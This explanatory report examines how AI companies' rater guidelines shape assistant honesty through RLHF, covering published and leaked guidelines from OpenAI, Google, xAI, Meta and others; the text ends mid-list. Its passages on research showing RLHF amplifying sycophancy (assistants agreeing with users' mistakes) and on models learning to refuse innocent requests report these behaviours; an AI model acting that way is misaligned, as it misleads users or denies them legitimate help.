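# Annotation guidelines and the honesty of AI assistants

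## What are annotation guidelines and how do they shape an assistant?

Annotation guidelines are the written instructions that AI companies give to raters, the people they pay to write, compare or score answers for assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini. (Companies and researchers also call raters labelers, annotators or contractors.) The companies then train their assistants on what the raters produce, so a sentence in the guidelines can affect the answers given to users who don't know the guidelines exist. Much of the text covers routine matters such as formatting, but a company also has to decide how heavily raters should weigh accuracy and admitted doubt against whether an answer is quick, useful and pleasant to read.

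In an invented example, a user asks at what temperature water boils on the summit of Everest, and a rater must choose between two answers. Answer A is "Water boils at 85 °C on the summit of Everest." Answer B is "Probably around 70 °C, though the exact figure shifts with the air pressure on the day." B is correct, but A is shorter and sounds more confident, and a rater with a few minutes per task may not look the number up. A rater who follows the guideline "Prefer direct answers and mark down hedging" will probably pick A, while the same rater following "Check factual claims before you compare style" will pick B, though either guideline could seem sensible.

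### Who writes them and who reads them

OpenAI's researchers wrote the annotation instructions themselves when they built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports that they hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data firm Scale AI, and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. They screened applicants partly on how often the applicants' judgments agreed with their own, with a soft cutoff at 75% agreement.

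The chain is longer now. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, put OpenAI's contractors at "thousands and thousands". Google gets thousands of its raters from GlobalLogic, a firm owned by Hitachi, according to a Guardian report reproduced in a sociologist's blog post, *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). A reviewer usually checks the rater's work. The staffing firm Handshake AI checks its contractors' work for OpenAI twice, once with an industry expert, and OpenAI reportedly does a third check, according to DigitalToday, citing Business Insider.

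A rater's current task looks much like the Everest one. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) draws on leaked OpenAI material to describe contractors who read a real user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique a set of answers. In one of the guides, OpenAI defines an excellent response as one that grasps the user's intent, gives helpful and accurate assistance, and reads as clear, natural and "appropriately warm". That definition doesn't rank accuracy and warmth for cases where a rater can't have both.

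A guideline can have many parts and change during a project. *Writing great instructions*, a manual by the staffing firm Mercor for people who run rating projects, gives a long list of parts: background, step-by-step workflow, task rules, a style guide, a grading rubric (a list of separate criteria, each with its own score), worked examples, and answers to common questions. Mercor also recommends a "clarification tracker", a spreadsheet where raters post hard cases for the client and staffing firm to decide. The rule that settles a difficult comparison may therefore be in a spreadsheet row that someone added last week. Because the rules change, Mercor advises clients to number each version and record which one a rater was using, so that they don't penalise people for breaking rules that did not yet exist.

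Behaviour specifications and system prompts are easy to confuse with annotation guidelines. A behaviour specification, such as OpenAI's public Model Spec, is a company's general statement of how its models should behave, whereas a guideline gives raters on a particular project criteria for judging pairs of answers. The distinction is not sharp, since Mercor points its readers to the Model Spec as an example of an excellent style guide. A system prompt is text that a developer places before a conversation for the assistant to follow, and its effect stops when it is deleted. A guideline affects the assistant through training, which editing a prompt cannot undo.

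### From a rule to a behaviour

Raters first write example answers, and the company trains a model to imitate those answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts at this stage. If the guideline discourages hedging, the examples will state facts such as boiling points without qualification, and the model will learn that manner along with the facts.

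Writing good answers is slow, so in the next step raters compare answers that the model has written. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) also justifies this step on the grounds that people can often recognise a good answer that they would struggle to write. Each comparison produces a preference label, which records which answer the rater judged better. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank four to nine answers per prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

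The company uses these labels to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward r. Training adjusts the rewards until they fit the raters' choices as well as possible, usually by way of the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

When two answers have equal rewards, a rater is equally likely to prefer either one. The gap between two rewards is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one answer to the other. Suppose 60% of labels favour the confident wrong answer about Everest. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so the wrong answer's reward is higher by ln(1.5), about 0.41.

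The reward model receives prompts, answers and labels, but not the guideline. A rule in the guideline can therefore affect the model only by changing annotators' choices.

The last step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The assistant generates answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. With no brake, the optimum is to give the top-scoring answer every single time, a result that *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) presents under the name "preference collapse". Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and training maximises

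average reward − β × drift

Drift here is the average logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new probability and its old one (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and β sets how much drift costs. The exact optimum has a simple form:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(r / β)

Suppose the starting model gives the two Everest answers equally often. RLHF multiplies the odds of the confident answer by exp(0.41/β). With β = 0.1, that factor is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, which turns the 50:50 split into roughly 98:2. The raters only mildly preferred the confident answer, which is wrong, but the trained assistant gives it almost every time.

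| Labels favouring the confident answer | Reward gap | Its final share, β = 1 | Its final share, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.41 | 40% | 2% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 52% | 0.08 | 52% | 69% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 98% |

The last column suggests why wording could matter so much. A guideline that moved a fifth of the labels, from 40% to 60%, would take an assistant from nearly always right on this question to nearly always wrong.

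The starting model matters too. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) gives a formula for the case of two possible answers, equivalent to setting β = 1. It multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by the share of raters the reward model predicts will prefer it. An answer the starting model never gives therefore stays at zero, whatever raters think. But a rare answer can become much more common. If the starting model gave the wrong Everest answer 1% of the time, the same 60:40 labels with β = 0.1 would raise that to about 37%.

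Some newer methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the separate reward model and train on the labels directly. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* gives the implicit reward in such training as β times the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old, which is the formula above, rearranged.

The example simplifies real training by assuming two possible answers, a reward model that fits the labels perfectly and an optimiser that fully maximises the reward. The reward models that Ouyang and colleagues tested predicted about 72% of choices by the raters whose labels they had trained on and about 70% of choices by other raters. The raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so there was little room for better predictions. To limit costs, a single rater labelled most comparisons, so no individual question had a 60:40 split in the data. A preference of that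 size exists only as a pattern across many questions, such as "the surer-sounding answer tends to win", and a reward model that has learned the pattern will presumably apply it to topics that no rater saw.

Adding more answers can even reverse the direction of the shift. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that under weak optimisation the shift depends on the average log odds over pairs of answers, not on which answer wins most often. For example, the confident answer might compete with ten different hedged answers, all equally common, beating nine of them 60:40 and losing to the tenth 1:99. The confident answer wins 54% of all labels, but the average log odds run slightly against it, so the hedged answers get the higher average reward. One honest answer that raters strongly prefer can therefore outweigh a mild bias against honest answers in general.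 The outcome depends on which answers raters compare as well as the rule they apply.

Shapira and colleagues also looked for such gaps in public reward models. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief to each, and scored 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, going along earned the higher average reward. They then generated many answers per question and kept the highest-scoring one, a simple stand-in for RLHF. As the number of answers grew, agreement with the user's mistake rose on those questions and fell on the others. This is decent evidence that the sign of the gap predicts the direction of change outside the idealised mathematics. Shapira and colleagues did not vary any guidelines, so their results are not evidence about the effect of guidelines. Raters may favour agreement without being told to,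 and other stages of training can also contribute to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

### Truthfulness and candour

Honesty includes both truthfulness and candour. Truthfulness is whether an answer's claims are accurate. Candour is whether the assistant volunteers doubt, error, bad news or disagreement when the user would want to know. The Everest example makes these look like a single quality because the better answer is both correct and open about its limits.

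Suppose a user asks an assistant to write a stronger opening paragraph for a café's business plan, and the plan's budget leaves out rent. The assistant writes a good paragraph in which every statement is true, but it doesn't mention the missing rent. A rater who checks the facts will find nothing wrong, even though the answer is truthful without being candid. An assistant can also be open about its doubt and still give a false answer, such as "I'm not certain, but I think it's 85 °C" when the correct temperature is different.

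Honesty also doesn't mean hedging as much as possible, because an assistant that expresses doubt about a plain matter misleads the user about how much people know. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict it accurately. Ouyang and colleagues thought the pumpkin would probably explode completely.

The distinction matters for guidelines because raters can check truthfulness far more easily than candour. They can look up a boiling point, but to judge candour they have to guess what a stranger would have wanted to be told. Ouyang and colleagues concede that raters may misread the intent of a prompt they didn't write. It is harder still to judge whether an expression of doubt is sincere. Measuring honesty would mean comparing a model's output with its "belief", and Ouyang and colleagues saw no clear way to do that,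 so they measured truthfulness instead.

Mercor's sample rubric has the same tilt. Its factuality row classes failing to correct a factual mistake in the user's prompt as a "minor error", the same grade as a small slip that does not affect the overall message. No row gives credit for unwelcome news that the user did not ask for, but a reviewer could mark the warning about the rent as an unnecessary detail under the conciseness row.

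### Do guidelines work as unpublished policy?

This suggests the hypothesis that annotation guidelines work as unpublished policy. If so, a company would decide how honest its assistant should be when honesty has drawbacks, record that decision in documents its users can't read, and train it into the assistant they all use.

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT "to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", since they wrote the raters' instructions and settled the edge cases. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) calls this arrangement "extension", in which raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers don't have time for, and the designers can overrule them. In Coyne's other two models, raters are either a source of evidence, chosen for what they know, or an authority, a representative sample of the public with some standing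 to decide.

There is also one case where an instruction to raters may have affected the finished model's answers. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that InstructGPT hedged too much partly because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility, which led raters to favour hedged answers and the reward model to score such answers highly. If they were right, a sensible-sounding instruction about honesty helped produce the hedged answer about the pumpkin. They did not test this by training a second model without the instruction.

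Anthropic's researchers reported in 2022 that, in their RLHF work, they for the most part let crowd workers (raters from online platforms) interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and did not filter them by agreement. This is a descriptive guideline, which asks raters for their own judgement, whereas a prescriptive guideline asks them to apply the author's rule even if they disagree with it. A company that works this way lets raters decide much of the policy, though perhaps less than it appears. Coyne notes that Anthropic kept a Slack channel for discussing hard cases, which gave the researchers' views some influence. Coyne also argues that many published instructions are too vague to convey anyone's policy. A rater told to make sure answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" can't tell whether to apply the company's standard, the community's or their own, so the labels reflect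 a mixture of standards.

The labels may also contain less judgement of any kind than the formulas assume. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two RLHF datasets and found that dropping the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They argue that the inconsistency is systematic, and that people often construct a preference on the spot from cues in how a question is worded. Guidelines are one such cue, so raters without firm views of their own may be the easiest to steer. If the inconsistency were random, guidelines would have less influence, since they can't steer people who are guessing.

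Several findings would count against the claim:

- Raters who receive different wording give much the same ratings.
- Ratings differ, but the trained assistants don't, because the drift penalty is strong, the starting model almost never gives the answer that raters came to favour, or later training washes the difference out. Companies also use AI models to score answers, which could bypass the human raters' instructions altogether.
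- Pay, deadlines or plain lack of expertise decide ratings, and raters pay little attention to what the guideline contains.
- The private guidelines turn out to repeat the published behaviour specifications. There would then be a policy, but anyone could already read it.

The most direct test would be to change one line of a guideline, collect labels for the same answers under each version, train an assistant on each set of labels, and compare how the two behave. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues called for more study of how different instructions affect the labels and how those labels then affect the model.

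## What do published guidelines say about honesty?

OpenAI printed an excerpt from its InstructGPT instructions in an appendix to the 2022 paper and linked to the full document. In the excerpt, OpenAI asked raters to judge whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, and explained what it meant by each word:

- A helpful answer follows the user's intention and helps them with their task. It uses clear language, answers the question the user meant to ask even if they worded it badly, asks for clarification when an instruction is too confusing, and doesn't ramble.
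- A truthful answer contains accurate information and doesn't mislead the user. A summary, for instance, should add nothing to the original, and no answer should make up facts or promote conspiracy theories.
- A harmless answer doesn't hurt people physically, psychologically or socially, or damage property, the environment or important institutions. OpenAI counted bad real-world advice as a harm.

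OpenAI also explained how to treat a question that rests on a false belief. If a user asks "Why did Hillary Clinton go to jail?", the answer should say that she has never served time in prison, not "It's not totally clear". OpenAI therefore wanted raters to mark down hedging when the facts are plain and to reward answers that correct the user.

When the three aims conflict, raters should in most cases prefer the more truthful and harmless answer to the more helpful one. The more helpful answer wins only if it passes a three-part test:

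1. It is much more helpful than the other answer.
2. It is only slightly less truthful or harmless.
3. The task isn't in a high-stakes domain, such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

Suppose a user asks for a week of cheap dinners. One answer gives seven full recipes but gets the cooking time for lentils wrong by five minutes. The other is entirely accurate but gives only two recipes. The first answer passes the test, so annotators should prefer it. If the user had asked about doses of a medicine, the third condition would not be met and annotators should prefer the accurate answer. The confident wrong answer about Everest fails at the first step because it is not much more helpful than the right one, only slightly shorter.

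OpenAI did not define "much" or "slightly". For borderline cases, it told raters to ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them. The guideline is prescriptive up to this test, which is descriptive because it relies on raters' own preferences. A rater who likes confident answers could therefore pick one in good faith.

The excerpt is less useful to a rater judging the café's business plan, which leaves rent out of the budget. OpenAI's definition of truthfulness rules out misleading the user, but all its examples are about things an answer states. The rater would have to decide on their own whether a polished opening paragraph misleads by leaving out the rent.

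### Helpfulness first in training, truthfulness first in testing

The published excerpt, in which truthfulness usually takes priority over helpfulness, comes from the instructions for the final evaluation, when raters judged finished models. When raters labelled InstructGPT's training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above both truthfulness and harmlessness.

Ouyang and colleagues disclosed the switch. They put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the evaluation "since this is what we really care about". Doing the same in training would have required difficult design decisions, mainly about when a model should refuse a request, and they left these to future work. The acceptable level of risk differs between applications, and a model that learns to refuse may start refusing innocent requests too. In the meantime, they let InstructGPT produce harmful or dishonest text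 if a user asked for it.

This explanation fits harmlessness better than truthfulness. A company has to decide when its assistant should refuse to write an insult or a threat, but an assistant can state a boiling point correctly without refusing anything. Some cases are harder, such as a user who wants a one-sided advertisement, and a truth-first rule might also have made the assistant say "I don't know" too often. Still, OpenAI could presumably have ranked truthfulness first and harmlessness lower, and the paper doesn't explain why the two had to move together in the ranking.

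There was no single training guideline, because OpenAI revised the instructions throughout the project as it found confusing passages and worked out what it wanted to measure. The published excerpt omits the instruction to reward epistemic humility, which may explain InstructGPT's excessive hedging. Someone who read only the excerpt would also get the order of the training priorities backwards.

OpenAI chose its raters mainly for their handling of sensitive material. It checked agreement on which text candidates flagged as sensitive and on how they ranked answers. It also graded candidates' written answers to delicate prompts, and asked which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about. None of this directly tested whether a candidate could spot a factual error, although the ranking test may have caught some people who couldn't. Once hired, raters were generally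 supposed to skip tasks that needed expertise they lacked.

The screening may not have affected overall preferences much. OpenAI also hired raters from the same suppliers without giving them the tests, and they preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the screened raters did. The unscreened raters also agreed with one another slightly more often, 77% of the time compared with 73%.

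Raters ranked the answers and filled in a form for each one. The form had a score for overall quality and yes-or-no boxes, including ones for invented information, harmful advice and expressing an opinion. It had no box for overconfidence, needless hedging or a missing warning. OpenAI could therefore count invented facts across thousands of answers but had no similar measure of candour.

### Did InstructGPT become more truthful?

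InstructGPT was more truthful than GPT-3, the model OpenAI built it from, on most of the measures Ouyang and colleagues used. One was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In the paper's introduction, they say InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, while in the results section they call the improvement small but significant. The smallest version of InstructGPT, however, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

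InstructGPT's clearest gain over GPT-3 was on tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, such as summarising a document. Raters found invented details in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's. When instructed to reply "I have no comment" if it wasn't certain, InstructGPT also tended to do so rather than confidently state a falsehood, and it was better at this than GPT-3.

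Truthfulness therefore rose under a rule that put helpfulness first. This is some evidence against the simplest worry about such rules, that assistants trained under them learn to mislead people. A false answer is usually unhelpful too, and a priority rule only matters when the two aims conflict. They may not have conflicted very often in OpenAI's prompts. About 46% asked the model to generate text such as stories or advertisements, another 11% asked for brainstorming, and only about 15% were questions with right or wrong answers.

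The final evaluation fits this reading. Raters were now instructed to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, and they still preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, so training that put helpfulness first had not ruined the model by the new standard. But GPT-3 often failed to follow the instruction at all, so the comparison provides little evidence about close calls between accuracy and helpfulness.

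These results cannot show how the priority rule affected truthfulness. InstructGPT differs from GPT-3 in its example answers, its preference labels and its reinforcement learning, and any of these could have made it more truthful. The helpfulness-first rule could even have limited the improvement. If raters had put truth first, the model might have invented details, for example, 10% of the time instead of 21%. Finding out would have required training a second model on labels collected with the order reversed, and Ouyang and colleagues report no such run. They did reverse the order for the final evaluation, but that changed only how raters scored the finished models.

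InstructGPT's handling of false premises suggests another reason for caution. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT replied that there was no clear answer but many theories, and credited one of them to "some experts". OpenAI's evaluation instructions gave a very similar reply, about Clinton, as an example of what not to do. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the training set contained few prompts with false premises. If so, the wording of the training guideline hardly mattered on this point, because raters rarely saw prompts to which it applied.

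### What other developers told raters

Other developers' published instructions range from a single page to a list of detailed rules. Nathan Lambert, then a researcher at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, wrote one of the shortest, *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023). Lambert asked raters to use a slider numbered 1 to 8 to show which of two answers was more helpful, and defined helpful as "whatever answer you personally find more useful". The document doesn't mention accuracy. Raters who didn't know the topic could do some light research or skip the task. Lambert warned them about answers that stopped mid-sentence, promised to do a task without doing it, or wandered into an imaginary conversation.

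This guideline is almost purely descriptive. Lambert based it partly on OpenAI's public instructions and linked to the same document that the InstructGPT paper links to. That document ranks truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness for most tasks, but Lambert's guideline leaves the ranking out. A rater using it to compare the two Everest answers would look up the boiling point only if they realised they didn't know it.

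The slider also has no midpoint. A rater who thinks two answers are equally good must choose 4, a slight preference for the first, or 5, a slight preference for the second. OpenAI let raters mark a tie in some cases. Raters who must choose without knowing which answer is right may go by small things such as fluency or a confident tone, and RLHF can then amplify that bias.

Anthropic's researchers had a demanding idea of honesty but gave crowd workers a much simpler one. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wanted an honest assistant to give accurate information, be calibrated, and be open about the limits of its knowledge. A calibrated assistant is right about 80% of the time when it claims to be 80% confident. Crowd workers can't judge this from a single answer, because calibration can only be measured across many answers.

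In the follow-up, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues asked crowd workers to chat with a model and pick the more helpful reply at each turn. They told the workers that lying isn't helpful and that they should reward only helpful and honest replies. They thought this probably explained why their models became more honest, though they had no comparison run either. They doubted that the workers checked many facts, since the models often gave web addresses that didn't work, which the workers could easily have checked.

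DeepMind took nearly the opposite approach with its Sparrow chatbot. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, divided good behaviour into 23 short rules. Raters tried to trick Sparrow into breaking a particular rule, then judged whether it had. After Sparrow was trained, the raters succeeded 8% of the time.

One of Sparrow's rules was to make only statements that could plausibly be true. This is a weaker standard than truth, and the false claim that water boils at 85 °C on Everest would probably meet it. DeepMind dealt with accuracy separately by having Sparrow show evidence from a web search. Raters judged that this evidence supported its answers to factual questions 78% of the time. Another rule barred Sparrow from claiming opinions or feelings. Sparrow could still correct a mistaken date under that rule, but it is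 less clear whether it could tell a user that their business plan was weak.

Sparrow is also unusual because the wording of its rules could affect the reward directly, whereas guidelines usually influence a model only through raters' choices. DeepMind trained one of Sparrow's reward models to estimate whether Sparrow had broken a rule, given the text of the rule and the conversation.

Meta wrote separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety when it built Llama 2-Chat, so that raters didn't have to weigh one against the other. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes training one reward model on each set of labels. The safety model set the reward for risky prompts and for answers it scored as unsafe, and the helpfulness model set the reward for everything else. Meta asked the people who wrote example answers to make them truthful, among other things, but it didn't train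 a third reward model for truth. A false but harmless answer, like the one about Everest, would lose reward only if the helpfulness raters had tended to notice such errors.

Nvidia's *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gave accuracy its own score. Raters marked each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For full marks on correctness, an answer had to contain no false or misleading information and leave out no necessary detail. Anyone who trains a model on these scores can choose how much weight to give each one, so raters don't have to settle the trade-off between accuracy and helpfulness case by case.

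| Instructions | Accuracy | Doubt | Disagreeing with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, InstructGPT evaluation (2022) | Usually outranks helpfulness | Don't hedge on plain facts | Refute false premises |
| Anthropic (2022) | Lying isn't helpful | Mostly left to raters | Mostly left to raters |
| DeepMind, Sparrow (2022) | Statements must be plausible; raters judge evidence separately | No general rule | No claimed opinions |
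| Meta, Llama 2 (2023) | Example answers should be truthful | No separate criterion | No separate criterion |
| Hugging Face (2023) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Nvidia, HelpSteer (2023) | Separate score from 0 to 4 | No separate score | No separate score |

The first column is much fuller than the other two. Most of these developers asked for accuracy in some form, but only OpenAI explicitly told raters when an assistant shouldn't express doubt and when it should contradict the user. None of them scored candour separately. The assistant that improves the café's opening paragraph but doesn't mention the rent could do well under all six.

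These documents date from a period when a typical task was a short exchange that a rater could read in a minute or two, and the same companies may use different wording today. Nvidia has continued its series, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) contains more than 40,000 human-labelled samples that include science, coding and several languages. But Nvidia has a reason to explain how it collected these data, because it releases them for others to train on. Companies that keep their preference labels private don't have that reason.

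### How much is public?

The best recent survey of what developers disclose is an annual index by researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 items, with one point for each adequate disclosure. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, though some of that drop may be because the team replaced many items and made several stricter. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30%, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models.

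One of the index's 100 points is for disclosing the instructions that a developer gives to its five largest sources of human-generated data. OpenAI didn't get that point. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers the o3 and o4-mini models, lists these instructions as "Not disclosed". The same report quotes OpenAI's statement that it trained the models partly on information from "human trainers and researchers", so there were presumably instructions to disclose. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, but that is a behaviour specification and the index scores it under other headings. In 2022, the company linked to a full set of rater instructions for a much less widely used model.

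IBM did get the point, although it hadn't published any instructions either. According to Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM said it had acquired no new human-generated data, so it had nothing to disclose. Instead, it used other companies' models, including versions of Mixtral, to generate training data for purposes such as following instructions and avoiding harm. If human raters helped shape those models, the raters' guidelines may have indirectly influenced IBM's model, and IBM may never have seen them.

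The scoring only roughly shows how many guidelines outsiders can read, and it makes the industry look more open than it is. A developer can earn the point by having no raters. A developer that hires a staffing firm has to disclose only what it told the firm, so the firm's own guide for its raters could stay private, along with any spreadsheet of later rulings.

Academic researchers publish their guidelines more often, though still in a minority of cases. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025 in leading conferences and a journal in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language. Guidelines were available for 34.1% of the tasks. By comparison, the papers stated how they had recruited annotators for 90.4% of tasks and how many items the annotators had labelled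 for 86.0%.

The 34.1% figure is less certain than it looks, because it is hard to decide whether a guideline counts as available. With so many tasks, sampling error would be only about two percentage points either way. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used an AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to read the papers, after checking it against 72 tasks that people had coded by hand. On the question of availability, two human coders gave the same answer only 66% of the time. Their agreement was 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the model's agreement with the final human labels was 0.43.

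The human coders and the AI model also had slightly different standards. The coders were to answer yes only if someone could realistically repeat the annotation from the materials, which ruled out dead links, while the model's prompt allowed them. The true figure is probably lower, both because of this difference and because the search favoured papers that mentioned human annotation in the title or abstract.

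The audit covers research papers, many on topics such as hate speech or translation, so it can't measure how open companies are about their assistants. It does show that researchers often don't publish their guidelines, even though scientists expect to repeat one another's work. Researchers who used human judgments to evaluate a model's output, the use closest to rating an assistant, reported less about their methods than those who built a dataset.

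Asking authors to improve their reporting has had no obvious effect so far. In 2022 the field's main association introduced a checklist that prompts authors to report how they collected annotations. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that reporting in general was improving before then and improved more slowly afterwards. They don't conclude that the checklist caused the slowdown, and the checklist may have formalized habits that were already spreading.

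## What do leaked guidelines say about honesty?

Some private guidelines have become public, usually because raters or employees passed them to reporters. Since 2023, news outlets have described internal documents from Google, xAI, Surge AI, Meta and OpenAI. The companies didn't write these documents for outsiders, so the leaks offer a partial check on whether private rules about honesty differ from published ones.

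### Quick checks and minor errors at Google

In July 2023, Bloomberg obtained the instructions that contractors used to rate answers from Bard, the chatbot Google later renamed Gemini. The contractors worked for firms, including Appen and Accenture, that supplied Google with thousands of raters. Alba (2023) reported in *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* that raters judged helpfulness with six-point guidelines, which covered qualities such as how specific, fresh and coherent an answer was.

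Raters also had to make sure answers didn't contain "inaccurate, deceptive, or misleading information". But Google told them to judge this from "your current knowledge or quick web search" and said they didn't need to do "a rigorous fact check" when rating helpfulness. Deadlines could be as short as three minutes, so raters often wouldn't have had time for one.

In one worked example, a user asks "Who is Michael Jackson?" and the answer says the film *Moonwalker* came out in 1983 instead of 1988. Google acknowledged that the date was "verifiably incorrect" but told raters that the error was minor in the context of the question. Alex Hanna, a former Google AI ethicist who directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Bloomberg that this approach could worsen chatbots' tendency to give details that look correct but aren't.

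The search rule limits how hard raters look for errors, and the film example limits how much an error counts once they find it. In the Everest comparison, the search rule would probably do little harm, since a quick search turns up the boiling point. The film example could matter even when raters know the right date. Suppose Google collected many comparisons between biographies of Jackson that differ only in the film's date, and raters thought the date too minor to matter, so they chose at random. The labels would split evenly, and RLHF would not make the right date more common. If the biographies with the wrong date also read slightly better and won 52% of the labels, RLHF with β = 0.1 would raise their share of the model's biographies from 50% to 69%.

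That is close to the worst case, though a rater could still have taken off a little for the error, since Google called it minor, not irrelevant. Google also had raters check evidence in a separate kind of task. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* describes one in which raters received a question, an answer, and some target sentences with their sources. Google warned them that answers may often misrepresent the evidence or add information that isn't in it. One example in the instructions concerned evidence about the right dose of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug.

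Google seems to have asked raters to check facts lightly when they scored helpfulness and more closely when they compared claims with sources. DeepMind divided the work similarly for Sparrow. The phrase "no rigorous fact check" is less alarming if someone else did the checking and Google gave the evidence ratings enough weight when it trained Bard. Outsiders don't know how much weight Google gave those ratings, and some of the people doing the checking had no medical training.

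Google replied that some of the workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation instead. It also said that the ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models" and were not its only way of promoting accuracy. The last point has some support. Before Bard's public launch, Google asked its own employees to rewrite the chatbot's wrong answers and sent them a page of dos and don'ts, according to 9to5Google's *Google asking employees to help train Bard by rewriting wrong answers*, which cites CNBC.

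The word "directly" makes the other claim hard to interpret. In RLHF, no rating affects an answer directly, because a reward model comes between them. Google's statement would be true whether Bard's training relied heavily on these ratings or Google used them only to measure Bard's performance. The raters told Alba that they didn't know where their feedback went, so they couldn't settle the question.

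Another leaked rule concerned Gemini. Android Authority, drawing on a TechCrunch report, said raters could no longer skip prompts they lacked the knowledge to judge. They had to rate the parts they understood and add a note about their lack of knowledge. Google replied that its raters perform a wide range of tasks across many products.

The note is a sensible precaution if Google uses it to discount or discard the rating. But a standard reward model wouldn't receive the note, so unless Google acted on it, a rating based on clarity alone would have counted as much as one from a rater who had spotted the mistake.

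### Political instructions at xAI

In February 2025, Business Insider reported on training documents from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which calls its raters tutors. The report drew on internal documents and conversations with seven current and former employees. According to a copy republished by BusinessGhana, *Inside Grok’s war on woke*, xAI told tutors training its chatbot Grok to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture".

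An instruction to look out for bias can make an assistant more truthful, but xAI's definition of wokeness is a problem because it includes being attentive to "important societal facts and issues", especially those of racial and social justice. xAI told tutors that understanding such issues was important, but that wokeness had become "a breeding ground for bias".

Suppose a user asks whether Black and white applicants are equally likely to get a mortgage, and Grok replies with accurate figures that show a gap. A tutor who checks the figures will approve the answer, but one who is watching for attention to racial justice might mark it down. The definition doesn't distinguish a slanted answer from an accurate one on a subject that xAI associates with slant, so each tutor would have to make that distinction.

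The instruction about "woke ideology" is a better example of guidelines as unpublished policy than Google's ruling on a film date, because it expresses a company's position on a political dispute. Anyone trying to get through a long list of examples could have made the film ruling. The reporting doesn't show how much the instruction changed Grok's answers.

### Documents held by staffing firms

Companies often share their guidelines with the firms that recruit raters, and those firms can leak them. In June 2025, Business Insider found that Scale AI, one of the suppliers OpenAI had used for InstructGPT, had left confidential training materials for Meta, Google and xAI in Google Docs that anyone could open. Ticong (2025) notes in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* that some of the files were also editable.

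The exposure is more informative about who holds guidelines than about honesty. A single supplier had the training materials of three competing developers, so one careless setting exposed all three developers' materials. Where strangers can edit a guideline file, a reporter can't be certain that the text is what the client approved, and a rater could in principle follow a rule that nobody at Google or Meta wrote.

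Surge AI is another such firm. It hires contractors through a subsidiary, DataAnnotation.Tech, to train models such as Anthropic's Claude. In July 2025, the magazine Inc. reported on a set of Surge's safety guidelines, which Surge had last updated a year earlier. Futurism summarised Inc.'s findings. The guidelines covered medical advice, sexually explicit content, hate speech and violence, among other topics, with examples of what a chatbot should and shouldn't answer:

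- It should turn down a request for an essay claiming that all gay people want to "push the gay agenda on us".
- It should agree to tell a joke about gay people, as long as the joke isn't insulting and doesn't put them at risk of harm.
- It shouldn't explain how to break into an office building, but it may give a general, high-level account of how burglars avoid security.

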